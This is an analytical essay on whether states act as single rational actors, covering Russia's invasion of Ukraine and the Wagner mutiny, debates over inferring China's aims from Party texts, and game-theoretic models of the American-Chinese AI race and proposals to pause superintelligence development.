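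The theory in this case was that states must prevent dangerous shifts in the balance of power. In his speech announcing the war, Putin called NATO's expansion a threat to Russia's existence. In December 2021 the Russian government had proposed a neutral Ukraine and the withdrawal of NATO forces to their 1997 positions. Mearsheimer and Rosato say that the United States rejected this out of hand, and that Putin then chose a war of self-defence and did not intend to conquer all of Ukraine. As evidence of deliberation, they cite the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, who said that Russia's decision-making mechanism had been "fully employed". They also cite a 2008 memorandum in which William Burns, then the American ambassador in Moscow, wrote that everyone he had talked to in the Russian elite, including Putin's liberal critics, saw Ukrainian membership of NATO as a challenge to Russian interests.

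Mearsheimer and Rosato's account of the diplomacy is too simple. The American reply of January 2022 refused to rule out further NATO enlargement, but it offered talks on limiting missiles and combat troops in Ukraine. Gluck also objects that Mearsheimer and Rosato ignore Putin's open hostility to a separate Ukrainian identity, and that they offer little evidence of deliberation beyond Lavrov's assurance and an old memorandum. Many senior Russian officials did not know about the planned invasion in the weeks before it, and by Mearsheimer and Rosato's own definition, a process is non-deliberative if people are silenced or information is withheld.

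Three days before the invasion, Russia's Security Council held a televised meeting on whether to recognise the separatist regions as states. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, suggested giving the West a last chance to negotiate. Putin interrupted him and pressed him to speak plainly until he supported recognition. Mearsheimer and Rosato themselves say that Putin relied on "only a handful of like-minded confidants". The Burns memorandum, written fourteen years before the decision to invade, shows that the Russian elite agreed about the danger, but not that they agreed on invading.

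In a 2024 review of *How States Think*, the historian Geoffrey Roberts partly agrees that the invasion was a rational response to NATO's military activity, but doubts that rationality requires deliberation. Stalin made decisions alone, but Roberts does not think this made his foreign policy less rational than Leonid Brezhnev's. Roberts also argues that a leader's worldview can determine which response to a threat seems right. Hitler may have had strategic reasons to attack the Soviet Union, but his ideology inclined him towards war and shaped how he fought it. Roberts applies the same argument to Putin.

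Another historian, Bret Devereaux, asks in *Fireside Friday, June 27, 2025 (On the Limits of Realism)* whether a leader who wanted to maximise Russian power would sacrifice his army for tiny gains of burned-out farmland. Mearsheimer and Rosato can reply that bad results do not prove bad reasoning. This defends the decision of February 2022 well, since many experts then expected a quick victory, but it is a much weaker defence of continuing the war for years after that expectation had failed.

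Overall, Mearsheimer and Rosato make a good case that Putin was not mad, but a poor one that the decision belonged to the Russian state. A more collective government might still have invaded. Joshua Kertzer, whose experiments found that groups are about as hawkish as individuals, says as much in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn't just one man making call?*

### Is one man's ranking enough?

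*Modelling risk responses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same issue in more abstract terms. It treats states as expected-utility maximisers that weigh the risk of nuclear war against their other goals. Its main example is the Berlin crisis of 1961, when Soviet leaders backed down after the Americans showed that they would resist and that they knew they had nuclear superiority. The post acknowledges that the model works badly for American military budgets, because each service used whatever arguments would bring it more money.

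A critic objected that states are under too little pressure to be coherent. A trader who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap, repeatedly ending up with what he started with, until he runs out of money. Markets remove such traders fairly quickly, but a large state can waste money and lives for decades without disappearing. The critic's example was the invasion of Ukraine. He thought Putin's domestic interests, and to a lesser extent Putin's Great Russian ideology, explained it better than any benefit to Russia and its citizens.

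The reply was that the model still works when a state's preferences come almost entirely from its ruler, or are ideological, because one person can still rank the options. The model has problems only when several power blocs make policy together and their combined preferences are not transitive, as with the three factions that together could not rank escalating, holding and withdrawing.

The reply is right about coherence. A ruler who cares only about staying in power may be consistent, so the critic's example does not support his general claim. The changes in Russia's war aims since 2022 do not make those aims intransitive, because a government may reasonably want different things after learning more or suffering losses. But the critic is right that a utility function fitted to Russian behaviour may describe Putin and not Russia. If so, an offer that would benefit the country may fail because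 it does nothing for him, and the goals may change when he dies or loses office.

### The Wagner mutiny

A more direct test of Russian unity came in June 2023. Yevgeny Prigozhin led Wagner, a private army that the state paid to fight in Ukraine. He had quarrelled for months with the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, who then ordered all such groups to sign contracts with his ministry. On 23 June Prigozhin accused the ministry of attacking his camps. By the next morning his men had occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, almost without resistance. A column drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow, shooting down several Russian aircraft on the way. Prigozhin turned back that evening after the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, negotiated a deal for him to go to Belarus and avoid prosecution.

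During Wagner's one-day mutiny, the Russian government did not control all of its armed forces, and most soldiers who met the column neither joined it nor tried to stop it. A model of Russia as one decision-maker could not represent such an event. But the war in Ukraine hardly changed. Russian commanders did not withdraw troops from the front to take sides, the government did not offer Ukraine better terms, and Wagner's fighters later joined the regular forces or went abroad. The mutiny shows that Putin's control over armed men was weaker than it had seemed, but not that Russia had several competing policies towards Ukraine.

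In a video on 23 June, Prigozhin disputed the official reason for the war. He said that Ukraine and NATO had not been about to attack Russia, and that Shoigu had wanted the war so that he would be promoted. If that is true, Shoigu had a private stake in the war of the kind that Jackson and Morelli describe. But Prigozhin is an unreliable witness, because he was about to march against Shoigu and had himself made a fortune from the state.

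Prigozhin's fate illustrates the commitment problem within a state. He had a strong bargaining position while his column was on the road, but he lost it when he sent his men back, and nothing could then hold Putin to the deal. Two months later he died in a plane crash. Western officials suspected an assassination, which the Kremlin denied.

### The talks in late 2026

Ukrainian, Russian and American negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026 without a breakthrough. Russia still demanded the rest of the Donetsk region, according to *Day one in Abu Dhabi* (Zoria, 2026). On the second day its delegation reportedly refused to discuss territory or a ceasefire and wanted to talk about European security (*Russia refused to discuss ceasefire or territorial issues on second day*, Meduza, 2026). Ukraine was ready for a ceasefire along the current front line.

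Poor information can hardly explain why the war has lasted so long. After almost five years of fighting, each government knows a great deal about the other's strength and resolve, so their estimates should have moved closer together.

A commitment problem explains the deadlock better, and it now affects Ukraine as well. Suppose the defender accepts a deal that gives the attacker 0.70, within the original bargaining range. If the surrendered land includes good defensive positions, the attacker's chance of winning a second war might rise from 0.6 to 0.75. The attacker could then demand up to 0.90, leaving the defender with 0.10, less than the 0.25 it could expect from fighting now. This is one reason Ukraine wants security guarantees before it gives up land. *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that Ukrainian, European and American officials were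 still discussing such guarantees on 4 December.

Russia's demands fit more than one explanation. Mearsheimer and Rosato would expect Russia to care about European security, and Moscow still wants NATO forces to return to their 1997 positions. But a government that cared only about NATO would have less reason to insist on getting the rest of Donetsk. In TASS's *Russia outlined framework for Ukraine peace at Abu Dhabi talks*, the deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, says that Russia will keep to "the framework approved by the president". His statement is consistent with both a disciplined state with fixed goals and a government in which only Putin's goals count.

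The American government has been less consistent. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, reportedly told NATO diplomats on 3 December that Russia was not serious about peace (Hyatt, 2026, *Marco Rubio casts doubt on Russian seriousness in peace talks, WSJ reports*). A few days earlier, President Donald Trump's envoy Jared Kushner had said that Putin "wants peace". The Financial Times reported that the administration wanted a deal by early January 2027, when the Democrats take control of Congress. Trump denies having a deadline (Glavred, a Ukrainian news site, *Трамп поспішає укласти мир до січня, Путін вимагає Донбас*, "Trump hurries to make peace by January, Putin demands Donbas"). If the Financial Times is right, the deadline has more to do with American politics than with the war, and Putin may get better terms by waiting. By 4 December the negotiators had not set a date for the next round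 of talks, and Russia was bombing Kyiv daily.

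## Reading China's aims from its official texts

Putin has explained his invasion of Ukraine in long speeches and an essay, yet analysts still disagree about his aims. Chinese leaders leave a much larger record, because the Communist Party publishes its official line every day. Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) tried to measure China's goals from this record in *What Does China Want?*, using about 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping. They conclude that China is a status quo power, meaning that it broadly accepts the existing order, and that its leaders care more about stability at home than about expansion abroad.

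Most American officials of both parties disagree. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, has written that China might turn to the Philippines or Vietnam after taking Taiwan. Rush Doshi, who helped design China policy under President Joe Biden, argued in *The Long Game* (2021) that Chinese leaders plan to displace the United States as world leader. He also relied heavily on Party texts, so the same kind of evidence has led to opposite conclusions.

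### What Kang, Wong and Chan counted

Public statements in China differ in authority, so Kang and colleagues chose sources close to the top leadership: the *People's Daily*, the official newspaper of the Party's Central Committee; the Party magazine *Qiushi*; and speeches by Xi and other senior officials. They used software to trace China's stated goals over time and looked closely at three phrases. Hawkish analysts often cite two of them, "struggle" and "the East is rising and the West is declining", as signs of ambition. The third is "no intention to replace the United States".

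Their essay for *Foreign Affairs*, *What China Doesn’t Want* (2025), gives the main results:

| Texts | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *People's Daily* | count of "the East is rising and the West is declining" | 32 articles |
| 176 speeches by Xi that refer to the United States, 2012–2024 | software that finds which ideas appear together | mostly cooperation, engagement and development |
| 290 speeches by Xi and two foreign ministers, 2012–2025 | close reading in Chinese and English | no stated wish to be a hegemon that sets global rules alone |

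"Struggle" mostly refers to domestic problems such as corruption and poverty, according to a reader's review of the study on the podcast site Sinica.

The argument that China's aims are old and limited depends more on history than on word counts. The Qing dynasty, which fell in 1912, ruled 13 million square kilometres at its height, and China today has 9.42 million. Its government does not claim most of the lost land, which lies in Mongolia, Russia and Central Asia. Kang and colleagues add that China gave up more than 500 square kilometres to North Korea in the 1960s and settled its land border with Vietnam by treaty in 1999. Even the dashed line that marks Chinese claims in the South China Sea comes from a 1948 map, made when the Nationalists still governed China.

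The Nationalists and the Communists fought a civil war, but after 1949 both insisted that Taiwan was Chinese. Their agreement is good evidence that the aim did not belong to one leader or party. But the aim may not be as old as Kang and colleagues suggest. In 1936 Mao Zedong told the American journalist Edgar Snow that the Communists would help Taiwan in its struggle for independence from Japan, as they would help Korea.

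### Objections to the evidence

A year later, *International Security*, which had published the study, printed four letters criticising it under the title *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026). Doshi wrote one, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall wrote another, and Jamie Gruffydd-Jones and Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou wrote the other two. Kang, Wong and Chan replied in the same issue.

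Minran Liu, a lecturer in international relations, describes Doshi's letter in *We want to know what China wants*, published in Pearls and Irritations. One complaint in the letter is that the study's selection of evidence makes it easy to mistake an absence of evidence for evidence of absence. Silence about an aim is informative only if leaders who had the aim would probably have mentioned it. Denny Roy of the East-West Center, a research institute in Honolulu, makes the same point in Asia Times, writing that Chinese officials never announce that they intend to bully a neighbour or carry out a cyberattack, but they do both.

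A small calculation shows how little a denial may reveal. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Chinese leaders have limited aims or want hegemony. Leaders with limited aims would deny wanting hegemony with a probability of 95 per cent, and leaders who wanted it would do so with a probability of 90 per cent. After hearing the denial, the observer should put the probability of limited aims at:

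(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

Such denials are not independent, because one Party apparatus controls the newspapers and the leaders' speeches. If the observer read a hundred of them and treated them as independent, the probability would rise above 99 per cent. Yet even twelve thousand articles may be little better than one as evidence of sincerity, although they are excellent evidence of the official line.

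The choice of texts can also distort the counts. Ghiselli and Hall point out that a search for "the United States" misses the euphemisms Chinese officials use when they attack it. Scobell and He (2026) quote one such euphemism in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*. In its national security white paper of May 2025, the Chinese government accused "some countries" of waging tariff, trade and technology wars against China, and plainly meant the United States. Suppose Xi talks about America warmly a hundred times and harshly a hundred times, but names it in 90 of the warm passages and only 30 of the harsh ones. Of the passages that name the country, 75 per cent would be warm.

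Newspaper counts have a similar problem. Lingua Sinica's *People’s Daily* explains that when Xi attends a summit, the newspaper prints a separate article on each of his meetings. A busy month of diplomacy therefore produces many polite articles, whatever the leaders think of one another.

These objections weaken the word counts more than the close reading of 290 speeches, because a careful reader should notice a euphemism. But close readings also reach different conclusions. The Asan Forum's *The Persistent, Soaring Ambitions of Xi Jinping’s “New Era”* interprets Xi's reports to the Party congresses as evidence of global ambition. In the 2017 report, Xi set a goal for China to become a global leader in national strength and international influence by mid-century. Kang and colleagues can answer that wanting to be a leading country is different from wanting to replace the United States or to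 make the rules alone. That is true, but their claim that China lacks "ambitions for global leadership" is still hard to defend as worded.

In their letter, Ghiselli and Hall also criticise the study for neglecting China's clashes with its neighbours. In March 2024, for example, the Chinese coast guard injured several Filipino sailors with a water cannon in the South China Sea. Ghiselli and Hall argue that even if China's goals have not changed, its pace of operations and tolerance for risk have increased with its capabilities.

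The unitary-actor model makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controlling a disputed reef is worth 5 to the Chinese government. When its navy is weak, the drawbacks of seizing the reef and building a base there amount to 8, so the government leaves it alone. Twenty years later the drawbacks have fallen to 3, and the government builds the base. Its neighbours now have good reason to be more afraid, even though its goals haven't changed.

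Kang and colleagues could therefore be right that China's territorial aims are stable and still be wrong to call it a status quo power. Roy thinks the claims have grown slightly, most notably in Bhutan, but considers China's tougher enforcement of old claims more important. He also doubts that domestic priorities make a government peaceful. Mao sent troops into the Korean War in 1950 partly because he feared that an American ally on the border would put political pressure on his new regime. Chan herself, in *The Defensive Aggressor* (2026), connects Beijing's search for stability with uncertainty in the rest of the world.

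### Objections to the question

Gruffydd-Jones (2026), *Correspondence*, questions whether data of this kind can measure a goal at all. He welcomes the challenge to the American consensus but argues that the data show only "what China says it wants". Kang and colleagues concede in the study that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric, but add that the words are at least what China wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones replies that this is still not the same as what "it" actually believes. His quotation marks around "it" hint at a further difficulty, since China may not be a single actor with its own beliefs.

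In a review on Sinica, a reader praises Kang and colleagues' findings but objects that they, like the scholars they criticise, treat the state as a rational actor and look mainly at its leaders.

It is also unclear whether a state's aims stay the same as its power grows. Many scholars of international relations expect a stronger state to want more, and Kang and colleagues present China as a counterexample. Jamestown Foundation's *CNP Part III* argues that growing national power drove a shift in Chinese foreign policy, and that the 2008 financial crisis accelerated it. But the policy may again have shifted because existing goals became easier to pursue, not because China adopted a new one.

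*The World That China Wants (Part I)*, a post on the blog The Scholar's Stage, gives a different reason to think that aims came first. In 1999 the China scholar Michael Swaine listed several claims about China's military power as myths, and all of them have since come true. An analyst who looked only at China's forces in 1999 would have agreed with Swaine, but one who read Party speeches and planning documents would have expected the build-up. This supports the method of Kang and colleagues, but not their reassuring conclusion.

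Some of China's aims may not exist yet. Liu suspects that China's leaders have no grand plan for 2049, and that what China wants later may depend on what happens to it now. The British cabinet of July 1914 did not decide what it would do in a continental war until the war began. Similarly, perhaps nobody in Beijing has decided what China would do in Asia after taking Taiwan, in which case no archive contains the answer to Colby's question.

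### How the authors defend their use of public words

Kang and colleagues defend the use of official texts in *Foreign Affairs* on the grounds that governments take great care over what they tell their own people, so even exaggerated propaganda contains clues to what leaders are thinking. *What Does China Want?*, from the newsletter Pekingnology, develops this argument by adding that a government that has taught its citizens for years that China will never seek hegemony suffers politically if it visibly contradicts the lesson. It also accuses hawkish analysts of a double standard for believing Chinese leaders when they sound threatening and dismissing them when they sound peaceful.

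The charge of a double standard is partly fair, but assurances of peace and threats are not equally informative. Almost any government will say it is peaceful, whatever its plans. One of the newsletter's readers points out that Imperial Japan described its conquests as a "co-prosperity sphere" that would free Asia from Western imperialism. A threat is more informative if a government would lose something by making it when it did not intend to carry it out.

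Kang, Wong and Chan (2026) also argue in *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks* that China's growth forces economies everywhere to adjust because China is so large, but that this differs from an intentional attempt to change the world order. Their distinction is a useful warning against inferring a goal from an effect. For example, a foreign factory that cannot compete with Chinese exports may close without anyone having planned it.

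### One sentence, three explanations

When Xi says that China has no intention of replacing the United States, he may mean it. He may also be trying to calm foreigners, or telling officials what line to repeat. Or people who disagree about how to treat America may have settled on the phrase because all of them could accept it. The sentence is the same in each case, so counting how often it appears will not show which explanation is right.

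Some of China's official wording has been chosen for an audience, and some has come out of an internal struggle. After Xi and Trump talked by telephone in February 2026, each government's account emphasised what suited it. Trump only listed Taiwan among the subjects they had discussed, while Chinese state media, according to Scobell and He, reported that Xi had told him to handle arms sales to the island with "extreme caution".

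The slogan "Chinese Dream" may have come out of a struggle inside the Party. *Chinese Politics Since Hu Jintao* (2023) argues that reformers launched it in late 2012 to weaken the Party's conservative left, but lost to the conservatives who backed Xi. If so, an analyst who read the slogan as a statement of national purpose would have mistaken one faction's tactic for China's goal.

Other evidence could separate these explanations, because each predicts something different:

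| Evidence | Sincere aim | Message for an audience | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | match the public texts | reveal other aims | record disputes over the wording |
| Budgets and deployments | suit the stated aim | suit a different aim | divide money among offices with different aims |
| An aim that leaders disclaim becomes cheaper | they still leave it alone | they begin to pursue it | the result depends on which office prevails |

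Some internal documents become public. In January 2013 Xi gave a speech to senior officials that *Qiushi* published only in 2019. He told them to build a socialism superior to capitalism and lay the foundation for a future in which China would, depending on the translation, "win the advantage" or "have the dominant position". The speech is more ambitious than most of his remarks to foreigners, but it contains no plan for conquest. Scobell and He recommend comparing texts written for internal and external readers, and think the priorities in the two are consistent.

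It is hard to infer a country's aims from the size of its military budget. China's economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023, and the government now spends almost $300 billion a year on defence, or about 1.8 per cent of output. If it had spent that share every year, its defence budget would still have grown fourteenfold. It is more informative to look at what the money buys. Landing ships and medium-range missiles suit a war over Taiwan, while a government that wanted to police the world would need many foreign bases. China opened its first foreign base, in Djibouti, only in 2017.

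The best test is what leaders do when something they say they do not want becomes easier to get. China's conduct on its land borders supports Kang and colleagues. China could now put far more pressure on Tajikistan than it could in the 1990s, but in a settlement that took effect in 2011 it accepted about 1,000 square kilometres after claiming some 28,000. Its conduct in the South China Sea is evidence against them. Xi said in Washington in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, and within three years it had installed missiles there. Chinese officials called the missiles defensive, which shows how loosely such a denial can be interpreted. The two cases suggest that Chinese leaders' restraint is genuine on some borders but that their reassurances at sea are much less reliable.

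### Does it matter that both sides speak of one China?

Kang and colleagues disagree with Doshi, Ghiselli and Hall about how much China wants, but all of them write as if China were a single actor. Scobell and He explicitly define "Beijing" as shorthand for the Party's most senior leaders, with Xi as the strongman among them, and treat bureaucrats both as important actors and as an audience for the leaders' messages.

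Treating China as a single agent does little harm on the question of Taiwan. Xi has the authority to order or forbid an invasion, and no known rival in the leadership wants to give up China's claim to the island. The leaders may well disagree about when to use force and how much to risk, but official texts would not show this, so analysts would have to look for evidence elsewhere.

The shorthand is more misleading when Kang and colleagues say that China is concerned with regime stability. Keeping the Communist Party in power is an aim of the Party, and a different Chinese government would not share it, though it might claim Taiwan just as firmly. The difference mattered in April 2025, when Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 per cent. His administration expected the economic pain to make Beijing give in. According to Scobell and He, Chinese leaders retaliated because a quick surrender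 would have made the Party look weak to its own people. A model of a leadership that wanted to keep its authority would have predicted this response better than a model of a country that wanted to protect its exports.

The study's speeches begin in 2012, but *Chinese Politics Since Hu Jintao* dates Xi's consolidated personal rule only from about 2016. Texts from before then are more likely to contain compromises or the slogans of a losing faction. Reading all the speeches as one author's words could make China's aims look more constant than they were, because rival groups can use the same phrase for different purposes.

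Even now, Xi does not choose everything that Chinese forces do. In early 2023 a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing that was meant to improve relations. Biden later said that Xi had not known where the balloon was. If so, it was a mistake to interpret the flight as Xi's response to the planned visit.

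## The American–Chinese AI race: who is racing

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all economically relevant work. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, answered that a halt in one country would give China an enormous advantage. The think tank pointed to Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*).

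Wu runs a company, and his roadmap was not a decision of the Chinese government. Americans similarly attribute a company's position to a country when they call the lead of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic an American lead. These companies are frontier labs, which develop the most capable AI models. Models of the race usually represent it as a contest between two states, although companies do most of the development.

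### From teams to countries

Later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in which the players are development teams rather than states. Each of n teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams.

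Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each such win is worth s·e more to it than a rival's. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when:

s = μ / (e·n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With eight teams, the risk is 87.5 per cent. If two teams halve their enmity, the risk falls to zero.

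The same technology therefore looks much more dangerous when an analyst counts eight labs rather than two countries, unless each government can make its labs act as one team.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. If two teams with the same μ and e know each other's skill, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The leader then cuts precautions just enough to discourage the team behind it, which means cutting almost all of them when the two are nearly level.

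### Two states that would rather not race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) model the race as one between states. They adopt two assumptions from Americans who want a government project to build superintelligence first. One is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and the other is that states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is self-defeating.

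They give three reasons. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack before the project is finished. A system strong enough to defeat great powers would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to learn how to control it. Whoever commanded such a system could also dominate the country that built it, so an American victory might end democracy in the United States.

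Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma. As in the security dilemma, each state would hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. Their payoffs, arranged here from one state's point of view, are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

(In the printed table one has to read the column player's payoff first, or holding back would be better whatever the rival did.)

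If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. It should hold back if p is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could work with quite imperfect inspections. The conclusion depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth only 3, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back.

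A danger to all of humanity may not stop a government from building superintelligence. In Katzke and Futerman's example, American leaders believe there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not. They consider these outcomes equally bad, so they go ahead. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent would reverse their decision.

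The argument about democracy fits badly into a model with whole states as players, because concentrated power is a loss for most citizens but could be a gain for the president, officials or executives who hold it. Suppose the person who decides values winning alone at 11 instead of 2 because of the power it would bring him. He then prefers racing whatever the rival does, so more trust would not change his decision. Like the biased leaders in Jackson and Morelli's model of war, he has a private stake in the outcome. The trust dilemma has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would be better off holding back.

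### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel and colleagues work out how bad a loss of control must be before a pause serves a state's own interest. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A pausing state develops superintelligence only with full safety, s = 1, while a racing one accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, s = 0.85. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C, which may be larger than anything they could win. If r is the rival's safety level, a state's expected utility is:

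P(win) · [s − (1 − s)·C] + P(lose) · [r·(1 − W) − (1 − r)·C]

The chance of winning depends on the gap between the two states and on a measure of uncertainty, σ. Take two equally capable states, with W = 1, σ = 0.2 and C = 1.5. If both choose the same policy, each has an even chance of winning. A state that races alone gains an edge of 0.15/0.2 = 0.75, and its chance of winning rises to:

1 / (1 + exp(−0.75)) ≈ 0.68

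A win by racing is worth only 0.85 − 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.625, because it may end in catastrophe. A lone racer therefore expects 0.68 × 0.625 ≈ 0.42. The lone pauser wins safely 32 per cent of the time and otherwise bears its share of the rival's risk, which leaves it with about 0.17. The whole game is:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Race | 0.42 | 0.20 |

This is again a trust dilemma. A state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 30 per cent likely to pause.

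Two equally capable states both race when C is below about 0.76, and when C is above about 2.16, each pauses even if the other races. Between these values, there are two stable outcomes: either both pause or both race.

A pause can be harder to achieve when one state leads than when the two are level. Suppose one state would win 73 per cent of the time if both followed the same policy, with everything else unchanged. The leader now pauses whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. But the trailing state's expected payoff is 0.269 if it also pauses and 0.274 if it races, so it races. Roussel and colleagues call this case Subversion. The difference is so small that raising C from 1.5 to 1.6 reverses it.

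When both states "pause" in the model, one of them still wins the full prize, so the 0.50 in the table is the value of an equal chance at safe superintelligence. The model has no payoff for an indefinite ban, which would give neither state the prize. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it, so σ measures how unpredictable the winner is.

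Their optimism rests on evidence that people increasingly see a loss of control as very costly. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the following month. But Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration's main AI policy document, *America's AI Action Plan*, came out that July under the heading "Winning the Race". If C in the American government's calculation fell because voters changed the president, C is hard to describe as the state's own estimate.

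Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that many smaller games go on inside each country, and that a party trying to keep the presidency may act against the nation's long-term interest.

### Who is racing in China?

The Chinese government has had a national AI strategy since 2017, when the State Council, its cabinet, published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That year the science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to lead development in different fields.

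DeepSeek, the Chinese lab that most alarmed Washington, grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose founder Liang Wenfeng set up the lab in 2023. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, came close to the best American models on many tests. Chinese companies also compete fiercely with each other. When DeepSeek cut its prices in May 2024, ByteDance, Alibaba and others followed within weeks, and Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97 per cent. A price war like this helps customers, but a state with a single plan to reach superintelligence would be unlikely to spend its labs' money this way.

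China's local governments also compete with one another for AI companies. Cities offer these companies subsidies, cheap offices and vouchers for computing power because officials want growth and tax revenue in their own area. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked a meeting of senior officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. His question suggests that the central government did not want much of the investment that an outsider might attribute to it.

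The central government's own targets mostly concern the use of AI, and a country can meet such targets with models a year behind the best. In August 2025 the State Council issued opinions on its "AI+" initiative, calling for AI to spread through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. It wants new smart devices and AI agents (software that pursues tasks with some independence) to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030.

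In the moratorium model, this policy suggests a low W. If the benefits of AI come mainly from using it widely, the country that comes second still gets a large share of them. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, equally capable states can sustain a mutual pause once C is above 0.23 instead of 0.76.

Some actors in China do seem to be racing. Liang has said that DeepSeek aims at artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities, and in April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to its development. Published targets are weak evidence of what leaders want, as the dispute over China's general aims showed.

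The government's treatment of chips is more revealing, because Chinese labs bear the consequences. In July 2025 regulators summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. In September, according to the Financial Times, they told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The companies wanted these chips, and a government trying to reach superintelligence as soon as possible would have let them buy as many as they could. A government that wanted to build up a Chinese chip industry would accept slower AI progress for a few years.

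### Who makes American policy?

American policy on chip exports looks even less like the plan of a single player:

| Date | Act | Effect on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Commerce Department rule | blocks the most advanced AI chips |
| April 2025 | licence requirement, disclosed in a filing by Nvidia | stops the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier rules |
| August 2025 | agreement with Nvidia and its competitor AMD | lets H20 sales resume if the government gets 15 per cent of the revenue |
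| December 2025 | announcement by Trump | allows the much more powerful H200, for 25 per cent |
| January 2026 | Commerce Department rule | reviews H200 licences case by case |

In January 2025, the Commerce Department published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. The next administration withdrew it in May, two days before companies had to comply.

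If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, letting China buy the means to build it in return for a quarter of the proceeds makes little sense. Other aims could make the policy look rational. Officials said the H20 decision was tied to a deal over Chinese rare earths, which American factories needed. David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, argued that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Either aim is possible, but the two imply different rankings of outcomes, and neither fits the April 2025 ban well.

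The American response to DeepSeek varied by level of government and by company. On 29 January 2025 Microsoft started offering DeepSeek's R1 model to its customers. Two days later the governor of Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state devices, and New York and Virginia soon did the same. The states worried about an app that sent data to China, while Microsoft ran the model on its own computers, so their actions conflicted less than they seem to. Still, an American company was helping to spread a rival Chinese lab's product while American politicians called it a threat.

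American states also regulate labs in ways that the White House opposes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. In September California passed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York followed with a similar law in December. That month Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, partly on the grounds that they would hold America back in its race with adversaries.

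Employees also sometimes have their own aims. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google workers signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter demanding the right to warn the public about risks without retaliation.

In September 2026 the disagreement reached the president and the heads of two AI companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* outside evaluators inside the labs, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Within days Trump rejected guardrails and said, as Axios reported, that AI needed only a strong and smart president.

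The White House was keener on the race that month than two of the leading labs were, and a model with one American value for C cannot represent this disagreement. The people closest to the technology apparently thought the danger was greater than the president did, or gave it more weight. They may also have had commercial reasons to want a slowdown, since it could preserve a leading lab's position.

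### Policy as the result of organised interests

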